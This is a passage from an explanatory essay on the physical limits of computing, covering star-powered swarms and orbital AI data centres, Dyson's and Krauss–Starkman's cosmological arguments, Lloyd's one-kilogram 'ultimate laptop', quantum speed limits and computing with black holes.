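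Nested shells do help if each operation takes the same amount of energy at any temperature. This is roughly true of ordinary CMOS, where the energy depends on voltage and capacitance. A joule that has powered a chip in the inner shell can then do more work farther out. Wright calculates that five shells at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K could supply 3.56 times the star's output as useful work, whereas a single shell can never supply more than the star's output. But the shell at 10 K would have a radius of about 1,500 AU. Two shells at 1,000 K and 300 K would supply about 1.5 times the star's output and would be no wider than a single shell at 300 K.

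### Data centres in orbit

So far, the only step towards star-powered computing has been to put AI chips on solar-powered satellites. According to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*, the start-up Starcloud launched an NVIDIA H100 in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it in orbit. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its own AI chips, the first orbital test of its Project Suncatcher. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google built the satellite with the satellite company Planet and will measure how the chips cope with radiation and extreme temperatures. In December, NVIDIA announced Kyber Galaxy, and *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) describes it as a version of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned for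 space. SpaceX will build it into its Starmind satellites, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026).

Sunlight is the attraction of putting computers in orbit. Google says that a solar panel in low orbit can generate up to eight times as much power as one on the ground. Getting rid of heat is harder in orbit, because there is no air or water to carry it away. Google's chips pass their heat through layers of metal to a radiator panel, but Scripps News reports that they can run for only about 15 minutes before they have to shut down and cool off.

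*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a preliminary design that sheds about 2 kilowatts through a 2-by-3-metre radiator while keeping the electronics at about 80°C. At that rate, shedding a megawatt would take 3,000 square metres of radiator. An ideal panel at 80°C that radiated from both sides and absorbed no heat would need only about 570. Part of the difference is probably because a real radiator is cooler than the chips and absorbs heat from the Earth and reflected sunlight.

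The solar panels need a similar area. Sunlight near the Earth delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels with an efficiency of 20% would need about 3,700 square metres per megawatt. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes combining the solar panels and radiators. Chips would sit between the solar cells on one face of a panel and the radiator on the other, and a satellite would consist of thousands of these panels in a long row. This saves the mass of separate structures and needs no moving parts for cooling. The design is also very similar to the satellites in Wright's swarm. A radiator at 120°C instead of 80°C could be about a third smaller, but the chips would leak more current and make more errors.

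The proposals are far larger than the tests. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists applications to the US Federal Communications Commission by Blue Origin for 51,600 satellites and by SpaceX for a million, with SpaceX planning to add 100 gigawatts of AI computing a year. The tether design would need about 300 square kilometres of radiators to cool 100 gigawatts of computing. That much computing would still use less than a trillionth of a percent of the Sun's output, and capacity would have to double 52 times to use all of it.

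### Dyson's argument for endless computation

A swarm cannot cool itself below the temperature of the radiation around it, but that temperature is falling as the universe expands. In 1979 Dyson asked whether this would let a thinking system survive forever on a finite store of energy. He assumed that a colder system thinks more slowly, in proportion to its temperature T. Each thought also takes less energy, in proportion to T, so the system's power use is proportional to T².

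Suppose T falls as 1/t, where t is time. The system has as many thoughts between ten million and a hundred million years as between one million and ten million, but uses only a tenth as much energy. The same holds for each later tenfold increase in time, so the number of thoughts grows without limit while the total energy stays finite.

*The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* explains why the system also has to hibernate. By Dyson's estimate, as the temperature T drops, the most heat a given amount of material can radiate falls as T³, while the heat the system produces falls only as T². Below a certain temperature, a system running continuously would overheat. Dyson's solution was to think in bursts and keep radiating in between. If the fraction of time the system is awake falls in proportion to T, its average power falls as T³ and the radiators can keep up.

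Now suppose that T falls as 1/√t. Each period ten times as long as the last still contains the same number of thoughts, but uses about a third as much energy. The total energy used over all time is only about 1.5 times the energy used in the first period.

Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, objected that a hibernating system needs an alarm clock. Every such clock eventually fails, and in a background of thermal radiation it also uses a minimum amount of power. A system with finite memory must also eventually repeat its thoughts or erase old ones. According to *Scientific Eschatology*, Dyson answered that the angles between stars could serve as an analogue memory, whose capacity would grow with the universe. Whether this helps depends on how thought works. According to *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, a finite store of energy would suffice only if life is analogue,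 based on continuous processes, and nobody knows whether it is.

### The limit set by accelerating expansion

Dyson's argument also requires the expansion of the universe to slow down, whereas observations since the late 1990s indicate that it is speeding up. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson himself for the point that his scheme fails if the acceleration continues. In that case, every observer has a horizon beyond which nothing can ever reach them. The horizon gives off radiation at a temperature of

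ħH/2πk,

where H is the long-term rate of expansion. This comes to about 2.7 × 10^-30 K. A computer can stay colder only by spending energy on refrigeration, so the energy per erasure stops falling and a finite supply pays for a finite number of erasures.

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated how many bits could ever be processed. They imagined self-replicating machines spreading out at nearly the speed of light, converting matter into radiation and beaming it home. Radiation can get back only from within half the distance to the horizon, a region with an eighth of the volume. Expansion stretches the light on its way, so on average an eighth of its energy arrives. The collector receives one sixty-fourth of the energy of the matter inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Dividing by kT ln 2 at the horizon's temperature gives a limit of 1.35 ×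 10^120 bits for all future time. If the machines instead computed where they were and sent home only the results, they could process about a sixth as many bits.

By comparison, the swarm at 300 K would erase about 2 × 10^64 bits in the Sun's remaining five billion years or so. The two totals differ by 56 orders of magnitude, of which 24 come from the larger supply of energy and 32 from the lower temperature.

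### The case for waiting

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argued that a civilisation that wants to maximise computation should gather resources early and then go dormant, because erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder universe. In about 1.4 trillion years the background radiation will have cooled from 3 K to the temperature of the horizon, and each joule will be enough for 10^30 times as many erasures as today. The mass of the Earth, converted into energy, could then power more computation than the whole observable universe could today. They called this strategy aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and offered it as a reason why nobody has seen any aliens.

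Achieving the full 10^30-fold gain would be extremely slow, because a computer's own heat keeps it warmer than its surroundings. At 10^-30 K, a machine as large as a supercluster of galaxies would need about 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the entropy of one erased bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10^-8 K more realistic, a temperature the background will reach in about 270 billion years. The machine would then run on 10 billion watts, as much as Zeus, and a signal would take 326 million years to cross it. Each joule would erase 300 million times as many bits as at 3 K, still far short of the full gain.

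### Dumping entropy now

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) replied in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that, in addition to the background radiation, any matter that has not yet reached equilibrium can absorb some entropy, and can do so now.

Take two blocks of material, one at 400 K and one at 100 K, that each need one joule to warm by one kelvin. An ideal engine between them can power a machine that erases bits and releases the heat into the colder block. The process ends when both blocks are at 250 K. Their combined entropy has then risen by

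ln(250²/(400 × 100)) = 0.45 joule per kelvin,

which is enough to erase 4.7 × 10^22 bits. The temperature of the background appears nowhere in this calculation. The blocks also still contain all their energy, so their owner can use it again when the universe is colder.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps a civilisation only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought that matter to equilibrium. Even then, it could wall off some of the background radiation and use it as a cold store for entropy. They caution that their model is crude because it leaves out how the background radiation thins as space expands.

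Bennett and colleagues make the stronger case, which is that a civilisation can compute now without reducing what it can compute later. The case for waiting depends on the assumptions that all stored energy is available for work and that entropy can go only into the background. The two blocks are a counterexample to both. This also weakens aestivation as an explanation for the absence of aliens, since a civilisation could stay active without losing anything. It would have an extra reason to seize as much matter as possible, which ought to make it easier to see.

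Yet almost all the computing would still happen late. The early erasures are free, but there are only 4.7 × 10^22 of them. By Bennett and colleagues' formula, the two blocks at 250 K could power another 2 × 10^55 erasures once the background reached 2.7 × 10^-30 K, if their owner could keep them insulated until then.

Even the early erasures of a swarm around the Sun would use up some energy, because the swarm radiates its heat into open space and cannot recover it. But uncaught sunlight escapes anyway. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star loses less than 0.1% of its mass as light over its lifetime. A civilisation that could convert the rest into energy would therefore give up very little by using the sunlight now.

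## A one-kilogram computer at the quantum speed limit

Landauer's bound limits what a computer can do with the energy it turns into heat. Quantum mechanics separately limits a computer's speed according to the energy it contains, even if the computer is perfectly reversible and gives off no heat. This limit determines the top speed of Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre.

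### The Margolus–Levitin bound

Two states of a quantum system are fully distinguishable if some measurement can always tell them apart, as with the 0 and 1 of an ordinary bit. In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E takes at least

h/4E

to change into a fully distinguishable state. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-second, and E counts only the energy above the lowest level the system can have. One joule allows at most 6 × 10^33 changes per second if the system alternates between two states. If it has to pass through a long sequence of different states, the maximum is half that.

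A gate needs this energy while it switches but need not turn it into heat, so the energy can return to the power supply afterwards. Flipping a bit in a nanosecond requires 1.7 × 10^-25 joule, about 17,000 times less than Landauer's bound at 300 K, so chip designers don't have to consider the quantum limit.

An earlier, similar bound used the spread of a system's energy instead of the average. A system can have a low average energy and an enormous spread, so the earlier bound would allow it to change almost instantly. The bound based on average energy rules this out.

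### One flipped quantum bit

A quantum bit, or qubit, has two fully distinguishable states, 0 and 1, and can also be in a combination of the two, called a superposition. Each energy level of a quantum system has a phase, which turns like the hand of a clock. For a level of energy E, the phase turns E/h times per second.

Take a qubit with two energy levels, a low one at 0 and a high one at 2E. Its logical states are equal combinations of the two levels:

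state 0 = (low + high)/√2

state 1 = (low − high)/√2

Both have an average energy of E. The phase of the high level turns 2E/h times per second, while that of the low level stands still. After half a turn, the plus sign has become a minus sign, and the 0 has become a 1. Half a turn takes

½ × h/2E = h/4E,

which is exactly the Margolus–Levitin bound. Lloyd notes that quantum computers based on nuclear spins and trapped atoms already flip their qubits in the minimum time for the energy they use, but that energy is tiny.

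A short proof shows that no other combination of levels is faster. Let x be the angle through which a level's phase has turned after time t. The system is fully distinguishable from its starting state only when the averages of cos x and sin x over all the levels, weighted by their probabilities, are both zero. For any angle x of zero or more,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

The average angle is 2πEt/h. Averaging both sides therefore gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t must be at least h/4E.

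### Speed from E = mc²

The most energy that one kilogram can supply is mc², or 9.0 × 10^16 joules. The greatest number of operations per second is then

4mc²/h = 5.4 × 10^50.

An ordinary laptop is far slower because nearly all its energy is in the mass of its particles, where it can't be used for computing, and because it uses billions of electrons to store each bit.

The total number of operations per second does not depend on the number of gates. If a designer divides the energy E equally among N gates, each gate can perform 4E/(hN) operations per second. Together they perform 4E/h, the same as a single gate with all the energy. Adding chips to a training cluster does make it faster, but each chip also adds mass, and therefore energy.

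### Memory from the entropy of radiation

The memory of the ultimate laptop depends on how many different states a kilogram of matter and energy can take up in a litre. That number is greatest when everything has turned into hot radiation. Radiation of temperature T in a volume V has energy

E = aVT⁴,

where a is a constant, 7.57 × 10^-16 joule per cubic metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Putting 9.0 × 10^16 joules into one litre gives a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 K, nearly 40 times that of the Sun's centre.

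Heating the radiation by a small amount dT adds an energy of 4aVT³ dT. Dividing by T gives the added entropy, 4aVT² dT, and summing from zero up to T gives

S = (4/3)aVT³ = 4E/3T.

This comes to 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2 converts it to 2.13 × 10^31 bits.

While the machine computes, it is in one definite state and has no entropy. The entropy of the hot radiation measures only how many states are available to the program. Lloyd included only light in this estimate, although other particles would also appear at such temperatures. Including them would make little difference because the entropy grows only as the fourth root of the number of particle types, so ten thousand times as many types would increase the memory tenfold.

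### Crossing time and flip time

The computer can perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on 2.13 × 10^31 bits, so each bit can flip 2.5 × 10^19 times per second, or once every 4 × 10^-20 seconds. Light takes 3.3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross the ten-centimetre machine, about 10^10 times as long as a flip.

During one flip, light travels 1.2 × 10^-11 metres, roughly three times the distance between neighbouring bits. Each bit can react to its immediate neighbours at every step, but a signal from the far side of the machine takes billions of steps to reach it. To use its full speed, the machine has to run a vast number of local calculations in parallel.

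At 240 gate operations per FLOP, the ultimate laptop could do all the arithmetic for a training run at the latency wall in 10^-17 second. But the run would take about five minutes if each of its 880 billion successive multiplications needed a result from the far side of the laptop.

A designer could make the computation more serial by concentrating the energy in fewer, faster bits or by compressing the machine. According to Lloyd, the time a signal takes to cross the machine would become as short as the time a bit takes to flip only if the kilogram were compressed into a black hole.

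### Why the machine could not run

Each error leaves a random record that the machine has to get rid of, and the quickest way out is as radiation from the surface. A ten-centimetre cube has a surface of 0.06 square metres. At 5.87 × 10^8 K it radiates

0.06 × σT⁴ = 4.04 × 10^26 watts,

slightly more than the Sun. At that rate, the machine would lose all its energy in 0.2 nanoseconds, before a signal could cross it, so it would need an equally large supply of new energy.

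Lloyd estimates that this radiation can carry away about 7 × 10^40 bits per second. If each error produces one bit, at most one operation in 7.5 billion can go wrong. The true limit is stricter because the record of a rare error takes up more than one bit, as it does in a reversible circuit. The bit count in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) lowers the limit to about one error in 300 billion operations.

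Storing the record instead of radiating it would help only briefly, because even at one error in 10^15 operations, the record would fill the memory in less than a microsecond. Lloyd concluded that the heat from correcting errors would force the machine to run more slowly than the quantum limit allows.

No container could hold the machine together either. Radiation exerts a pressure equal to a third of its energy per unit volume, so the pressure here is 3 × 10^19 newtons per square metre, almost 200 million times the pressure at which Sandberg expected diamond to collapse.

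Nobody knows how to release all the energy in matter. Nuclear fusion releases less than 1% of it, because the protons and neutrons remain. Lloyd assumed the laptop could convert them to energy too, arguing that a black hole could form and evaporate inside it without preserving their number.

The calculation also assumes complete control over the machine's state, with no disturbance from outside. Quantum computers work at low energies because low energy makes this control possible. To illustrate computing at high energy, Lloyd considered two heavy nuclei colliding in a particle accelerator. The collision lasts about 10^-25 second, which allows roughly 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits. An experimenter can choose how the nuclei start out but cannot direct the individual operations.

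### A kilogram of ordinary matter

Lloyd also estimated what a kilogram could do without turning into radiation. It contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and each could store one bit. The electrical forces that hold atoms together could perform about 10^15 operations per bit per second, which gives a total of

10^25 × 10^15 = 10^40 operations per second.

The Margolus–Levitin bound explains the second number. Performing 10^15 operations per second requires 1.7 × 10^-19 joule, about the energy of a chemical bond.

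This is ten orders of magnitude slower than the ultimate laptop, but about 10^22 times faster than a Blackwell Ultra chip, counting each FLOP as 240 gate operations. Such a machine is more plausible because experimenters already store bits in single nuclei and atoms. Heat would still severely limit it. A ten-centimetre cube at 300 K radiates about 28 watts, enough to erase 10^22 bits per second at Landauer's bound, so the machine could erase only one bit for every 10^18 operations. Reading the whole memory once at a trillion bits per second would take about 300,000 years.

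### Bremermann's limit

Bremermann's earlier speed limit combines E = mc² with the uncertainty principle. It is

c²/h = 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram,

a quarter of Lloyd's number. It provides a rough test for secret keys. If trying a key takes one operation, a computer with the mass of the Earth, working at Bremermann's limit, could try every 256-bit key in about two and a half minutes. With 512-bit keys it would need 5 × 10^71 years.

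The number is more reliable than its derivation. The spread in a system's energy limits how quickly its state can change. The uncertainty principle was commonly taken to mean instead that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes a time of at least about ħ/ΔE. Lloyd credits Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm with refuting this interpretation.

Critics also objected that Bremermann had overlooked distinct states with the same energy. Sending a photon down one of a thousand optical fibres conveys almost 10 bits, although its energy would be the same in any of them. The number of bits in a message therefore depends on more than its energy. Margolus and Levitin avoided this problem by counting changes between distinguishable states instead of bits sent.

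### Jordan's objection

Lloyd calculated his total by treating every operation as a change into a fully distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that a quantum computer can perform many operations within one such change. He adapted a design by Richard Feynman in which a marker moves along a row of positions and each move applies one gate. When the marker is at position 7, the computer has applied seven gates.

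A quantum marker can be spread over many positions at once. For a computation of G gates, Jordan added idle steps before and after the real ones and made the marker about G positions wide. In outline, the computation then runs as follows:

1. The marker starts in the first idle stretch, where the computer has not yet applied any gates.
2. It drifts across the G real gates. How many of them the computer has applied is now uncertain, but it always applies them in the right order.
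3. It ends up in the last idle stretch, where all the gates are complete and the answer is ready.

The computer passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, whether G is a hundred or a billion. A wider marker also has less energy. In this design, making the computation a thousand times longer reduces the gates per second to a thousandth and the energy to a millionth, so the number of gates per second per joule rises a thousandfold. This ratio has no upper limit. The marker spreads out as it moves, but in Jordan's worked example the finished answer still appears with a probability of at least 88%.

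Sinitsyn (2017) found a simpler case in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*. A computer receives a long string of 0s and 1s and must name one of two numbers, 0 or n, that is not the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 2n. An ordinary computer would update a stored remainder each time a 1 arrives. Sinitsyn instead rotates a single qubit by 1/n of a full flip for each 1. A remainder of 0 leaves the qubit in its starting state and a remainder of n leaves it fully flipped, so a final measurement can always rule out one of the two. With n = 1,000, each step takes a thousandth of the time of a full flip at the same strength of control. However, small errors in the rotations add up, and if each rotation is typically off by 0.01 radian, the chance of a wrong answer in the worst case reaches 10% after about 1,000 rotations.

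### What remains of the bound

The theorem still holds, and it limits the speed of any computer that stores each result in a form it could read reliably, as all ordinary computers do. Jordan disproved only the more general claim that energy alone limits the number of logical operations per second.

His designs need ever stronger forces between the qubits to go faster at a fixed energy. He left open whether a design with forces of limited strength could do the same, so he did not conclude that speed is unlimited. It was also unknown whether such low-energy computers could withstand noise. Sinitsyn raised the same doubt about error correction and added that simulating a set of gates is not the same as running a complete algorithm.

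Jordan suggested that signal speed and the density of qubits could restore a limit. A gate acting on two neighbouring qubits takes at least as long as light takes to travel between them. In the ultimate laptop, neighbouring bits are 3.6 × 10^-12 metre apart, so each could take part in at most 8 × 10^19 operations per second. The whole machine could perform about 2 × 10^51 operations per second, only three times Lloyd's figure. For ordinary matter with 10^25 bits in a litre, the same estimate gives 6 × 10^42 operations per second, several hundred times Lloyd's 10^40. Both estimates leave out constant factors, but they suggest that Jordan's objection would not raise the limit by many orders of magnitude.

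Margolus (2021), in *Counting distinct states in physical dynamics*, replied that energy still matters for a computer that has to fit into real space. A fast computer needs small parts packed closely together, so its signals must be narrow. Confining a signal this way takes momentum, and therefore energy. Spreading the signal along its path, as Jordan does with the marker, leaves it just as narrow in the other two directions. The argument is plausible for signals that travel through space, but Margolus states it in a single paragraph and does not calculate the minimum energy per step. Until someone does, 5.4 × 10^50 is better read as an estimate for a machine of this size and density than as a proven maximum for any one-kilogram computer.

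### The computational capacity of the universe

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the same reasoning to everything we can observe. He took the age of the universe as about 10^10 years and the average density of matter as 10^-27 kilogram per cubic metre. Light could have travelled about 10^26 metres in that time, and a region of that size contains roughly 10^51 kilograms. Its energy allows about 10^102 operations per second, or roughly 10^120 over the age of the universe. Lloyd ignored small numerical factors throughout.

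Turning all the matter into radiation would provide about 10^90 bits of memory. If gravity can also store information, the Bekenstein bound allows up to 10^120 bits, though Lloyd cautioned that an exact count needs a quantum theory of gravity.

He interpreted these numbers in three ways. They are the maximum amount of computation that all the matter in the universe could have done so far, and the minimum that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe's history. More controversially, they are the amount of computation the universe itself has done, if every interaction between particles counts as an operation. Jordan's objection applies to the first two interpretations, because both treat the Margolus–Levitin bound as a limit on logical operations.

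Krauss and Starkman's limit on future computation, 1.35 × 10^120 bits, is almost the same as Lloyd's number but does not independently confirm it, because both calculations divide the energy of the matter within a cosmic horizon by ħ times the universe's expansion rate.

Lloyd estimated that all the computers built by about 2002 had performed at most about 2 × 10^31 operations. The ultimate laptop could perform that many in the time it takes one of its bits to flip.

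## A computer dense enough to become a black hole

Compressing the one-kilogram computer would shorten the time its signals take to cross it. At a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metre, it would become a black hole. A heavier machine would become one at a lower density, though its own weight would usually crush it much earlier. Gravity therefore limits the mass, memory and speed of a machine of any given width. Several physicists have asked whether a black hole could compute.

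### How pressure adds to gravity

In Newton's theory, a strong enough material could hold up a ball of any density against its own weight. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, pressure produces gravity too. Material with density ρ and pressure p attracts its surroundings as if its density were

ρ + 3p/c².

The second term is negligible inside a planet, but in a very compact ball, the pressure that supports the weight adds noticeably to that weight, so still more pressure is needed.

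For a ball of uniform density with radius R and Schwarzschild radius r, the pressure at the centre is

ρc² (1 − s)/(3s − 1), where s = √(1 − r/R).

The table compares this with the Newtonian formula used for a planet-sized machine. Both columns are in units of ρc².

| Radius, in Schwarzschild radii | Central pressure, Einstein | Central pressure, Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
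| 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| 1.125 | infinite | 0.22 |

At nine-eighths of the Schwarzschild radius, s is one third, so the denominator is zero and no finite pressure can support the ball. In 1959 Hans Buchdahl proved that the same limit applies to other static balls if their density does not increase outwards and their pressure is the same in all directions. Real materials would collapse before reaching this limit. At 1.25 Schwarzschild radii, the pressure would already have to exceed the material's energy per unit volume, including the energy in its mass, and no known substance can produce such a pressure.

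### The heaviest cold objects

Cold matter resists compression because no two electrons can occupy the same state. Suppose a ball of radius R contains N protons and as many electrons. Each electron has a space about R/N^(1/3) wide, and the uncertainty principle gives a particle in so small a space a large momentum. In a dense enough ball, the electrons move at nearly the speed of light, and each has an energy of about

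ħcN^(1/3)/R.

The gravitational energy per proton is about GNm²/R, where m is the proton's mass. Both energies grow as 1/R when the ball shrinks, so if gravity is the stronger of the two, shrinking does not restore the balance. Gravity wins when N exceeds

(ħc/Gm²)^(3/2) = 2.2 × 10^57,

which is about 1.9 solar masses of protons. Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar's full calculation gives 1.4 solar masses. This is the greatest mass of a white dwarf, the burnt-out core of an ordinary star.

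In a heavier core, electrons and protons combine into neutrons, which resist compression in the same way and also repel each other at short range. The result is a neutron star, typically with 1.4 solar masses and a radius of about 12 kilometres, three times its Schwarzschild radius. Neutron stars can reach a little over two solar masses, or somewhat more if they spin fast. The limit is uncertain because nobody knows precisely how matter behaves at such densities.

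Heavier stars avoid collapse only because they are hot, and only until their fuel runs out. A cold, compact computer much heavier than two Suns would collapse whatever it was made of. Chronos, Sandberg's ball of quark matter, would have had 250,000 times the mass of the Sun.

### Low density does not prevent collapse

A ball of density ρ lies inside its own Schwarzschild radius once its radius reaches

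√(3c²/8πGρ).

| Density of | Radius | Mass | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An atomic nucleus | 26 km | 9 Suns | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Water | 4.0 × 10^11 m | 140 million Suns | 45 minutes |
| Air | 1.2 × 10^13 m | 3.9 billion Suns | 21 hours |

A ball of water with a radius 2.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun would therefore be a black hole without being compressed. In practice it would collapse long before it grew that large. A ball of water as heavy as the heaviest neutron star would have a radius of about a million kilometres, one four-hundredth of the figure in the table, and beyond that mass no cold material could support itself against its own gravity. Fusion might delay the collapse for a while by keeping the ball hot. Without any support, a ball with the density of water would collapse in about 35 minutes, whatever its size.

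The parts of a machine can avoid collapse by orbiting one another, as the stars in a galaxy do. A part moving at speed v on a circular orbit around most of the mass is

c²/2v²

An object orbiting at the Earth's speed of 30 kilometres per second is 50 million Schwarzschild radii from the centre of the mass it orbits. A swarm with the mass of the water ball, orbiting at that speed at its outer edge, would have a radius of about 2,100 light years, and a signal would take 4,200 years to cross it instead of 45 minutes.

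Faster orbits allow a smaller swarm. If the parts orbited at a tenth of the speed of light, a signal could cross the swarm in 37 hours, but parts on crossing orbits would meet at tens of thousands of kilometres per second. Close encounters would also slowly eject some parts from the swarm and send others inwards. Around a black hole that does not spin, no circular orbit within three Schwarzschild radii is stable. A designer can therefore add mass almost without limit, but signal delays must grow with it.

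### The Bekenstein bound

Gravity also limits memory. According to the Bekenstein bound, a system with energy E that fits into a sphere of radius R can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits. Bekenstein imagined lowering an object into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from the outside world, so the hole's own entropy must rise by at least as much, or the total would fall. How much the hole grows depends on the object's energy and size, which therefore limit the entropy it could have had. As Cao, Chen and Li (2008), in *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem*, explain, this form of the bound applies to complete, isolated systems whose own gravity is weak.

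For one kilogram in a sphere with a volume of one litre, the bound is 1.6 × 10^42 bits. The hot radiation of the ultimate laptop holds only 2.1 × 10^31, so the bound is no guide to what such a machine could store. A black hole reaches it exactly. Substituting the greatest energy that fits into the sphere, c⁴R/2G, gives

πR²c³/(ħG ln 2),

or 1.7 × 10^70 bits for a radius of one metre. The maximum memory grows with the surface area of the sphere, so doubling the radius allows four times as many bits, although the volume is eight times as large.

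Counting particles leads to the same pattern. A particle of light confined to a sphere of radius R has an energy of at least roughly ħc/R, because its wavelength has to fit inside. The total energy can't exceed c⁴R/2G without causing a collapse. This limit rises in proportion to R, while the minimum energy per particle falls as 1/R, so the number of particles can grow as R². *Quantum-enhanced measurements*, a 2004 paper by Giovannetti, Lloyd and Maccone, also finds that the maximum number grows as R², in agreement with the Bekenstein bound.

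Ordinary hot radiation holds many fewer bits than this count allows, because most of its particles have far more than the minimum energy. A sphere of one-metre radius filled with light and on the verge of collapse would hold about 2 × 10^52 bits, if we ignore gravity's effect on the light. Only a black hole, or something very close to one, could hold about 10^18 times more.

### A speed limit set by width

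By the Margolus–Levitin bound, a machine with energy E can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. A machine of width D can contain at most c⁴D/4G of energy before it becomes a black hole. Together, these limits allow at most

Dc⁴/(2πGħ)

operations per second, or 1.8 × 10^77 for each metre of width.

| Width | Greatest mass | Operations per second | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 5.6 Earths | 1.8 × 10^76 | 4.3 × 10^67 |
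| 12,700 km (the Earth) | 2,200 Suns | 2.3 × 10^84 | 7.0 × 10^83 |
| 3.4 AU (a star-powered swarm at 300 K) | 86 million Suns | 9.3 × 10^88 | 1.1 × 10^93 |

These figures are for black holes. By Buchdahl's theorem, a static ball can have at most eight-ninths of the mass of a black hole of the same radius, and therefore at most eight-ninths of the speed. Sandberg credited Chronos with 10^85 operations per second, about 270 times the maximum for a machine 200 kilometres wide. The other machines in earlier sections are far from the limit. The Earth's radius, for example, is about 700 million times its Schwarzschild radius.

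Speed grows only with the machine's width, not its volume, because filling every tiny cell of space and time with activity would take far too much energy. The smallest meaningful cell would be about one Planck length wide, or 1.6 × 10^-35 metre, the scale at which gravity and quantum effects become equally important. Lloyd (2012), in *The quantum geometric limit*, remarks that one might have expected the number of operations to depend on how many of these cells fit into the machine. *Limits on Spacetime Foam* (2009) calculates that, in a sphere two metres wide, each operation during one crossing time needs a cube about 10^-23 metre across, or 700 billion Planck lengths.

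At the limit, the number of operations per second is proportional to D and the number of bits is proportional to D², so each bit flips less often in a larger machine. On average, a bit flips once in about seven crossing times, whatever the width. A larger machine at the limit therefore has more memory but takes longer to perform each step of a serial computation.

The limit combines quantum mechanics with general relativity, although physicists have no complete theory that unites them. Cao and colleagues tried to check whether gravity changes the first half of the argument. Every process in a strong gravitational field runs slow as seen from far away, which should reduce the number of operations. But gravity also stretches the space inside a static ball, so more parts fit in. In their relativistic calculation, which they call tentative, the two effects cancel. They also found that a formula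 Lloyd had proposed earlier must be wrong because it implied that a ball of light performs no operations.

Jordan's objection applies here too, because the limit is on changes between fully distinguishable states, not on logical steps. Lloyd's count also includes activity that would not normally be called computing, because his definition attributes operations to any body with energy, even one that is in thermal equilibrium and never changes.

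### A one-kilogram black hole

A black hole with a mass of one kilogram could hold 3.8 × 10^16 bits, about five million gigabytes. This is far less than the ultimate laptop could hold, and even less than a kilogram of ordinary matter could hold at one bit per nucleus. Black holes hold the most bits for their size, but not for their mass. The number of bits per kilogram grows with the mass of the hole, and exceeds that of ordinary matter only above about 260,000 tonnes.

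Compressing the computer does not change its total computing speed, because its energy stays the same. If the hole's energy is spread evenly over its bits, each bit flips once every 7 × 10^-35 seconds. A signal can travel round the hole in 1.6 × 10^-35 seconds, so each bit can receive a signal from every other bit before it flips again. Lloyd therefore called the hole's computation serial.

If each successive multiplication in the training run at the latency wall needed a signal from the far side of the computer, the uncompressed laptop would take about five minutes. The same number of signals around the black hole would take 10^-23 second, far less than the 10^-17 second needed for the arithmetic.

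The hole might not last that long. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes radiate heat and gradually evaporate. Smaller holes are hotter, and a one-kilogram hole would have a temperature of about 10^23 K. Its lifetime depends on how many types of particle it can emit.

The textbook formula, which Reilly and Lloyd use, is

5120πG²M³/ħc⁴,

or 8 × 10^-17 second for one kilogram. It treats the hole as a perfect radiator that emits only light. Lloyd's earlier estimate allowed for up to about a hundred types of particle and came to about 10^-19 second, enough for 10^32 operations. He expected even more types to appear at this temperature, which would shorten the lifetime further. Dvali and Osmanov (2023), in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, also assume about a hundred types. By their formula, the hole would lose half its mass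 in 7 × 10^-19 second.

The training run would therefore finish within the textbook lifetime but not within either of the shorter ones. By the end of its life, the hole would have released as much energy as 21 million tonnes of TNT.

### Programming the hole and reading the answer

Lloyd described how a black hole might carry out a chosen computation:

1. The operator arranges matter so that its state encodes the program and the data, and lets it collapse into a hole.
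2. The hole's own dynamics process the information.
3. The hole evaporates, and the operator works out the answer from correlations between the particles of Hawking radiation.

In the classical theory, no information can leave a black hole, and Hawking's original calculation gives purely random radiation. Lloyd relied on work in string theory suggesting that information about how the hole formed survives and escapes in altered form.

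Even then, according to Reilly and Lloyd, an operator could not extract a result during the first half of the hole's life, because the particles emitted in that time look completely random. Later particles are correlated with earlier ones, so an operator who has collected all the radiation so far could in principle extract a result. Dvali and Osmanov explain that each emission departs from pure randomness by only about one part in the hole's entropy, which is roughly one part in 3 × 10^16 for a one-kilogram hole.

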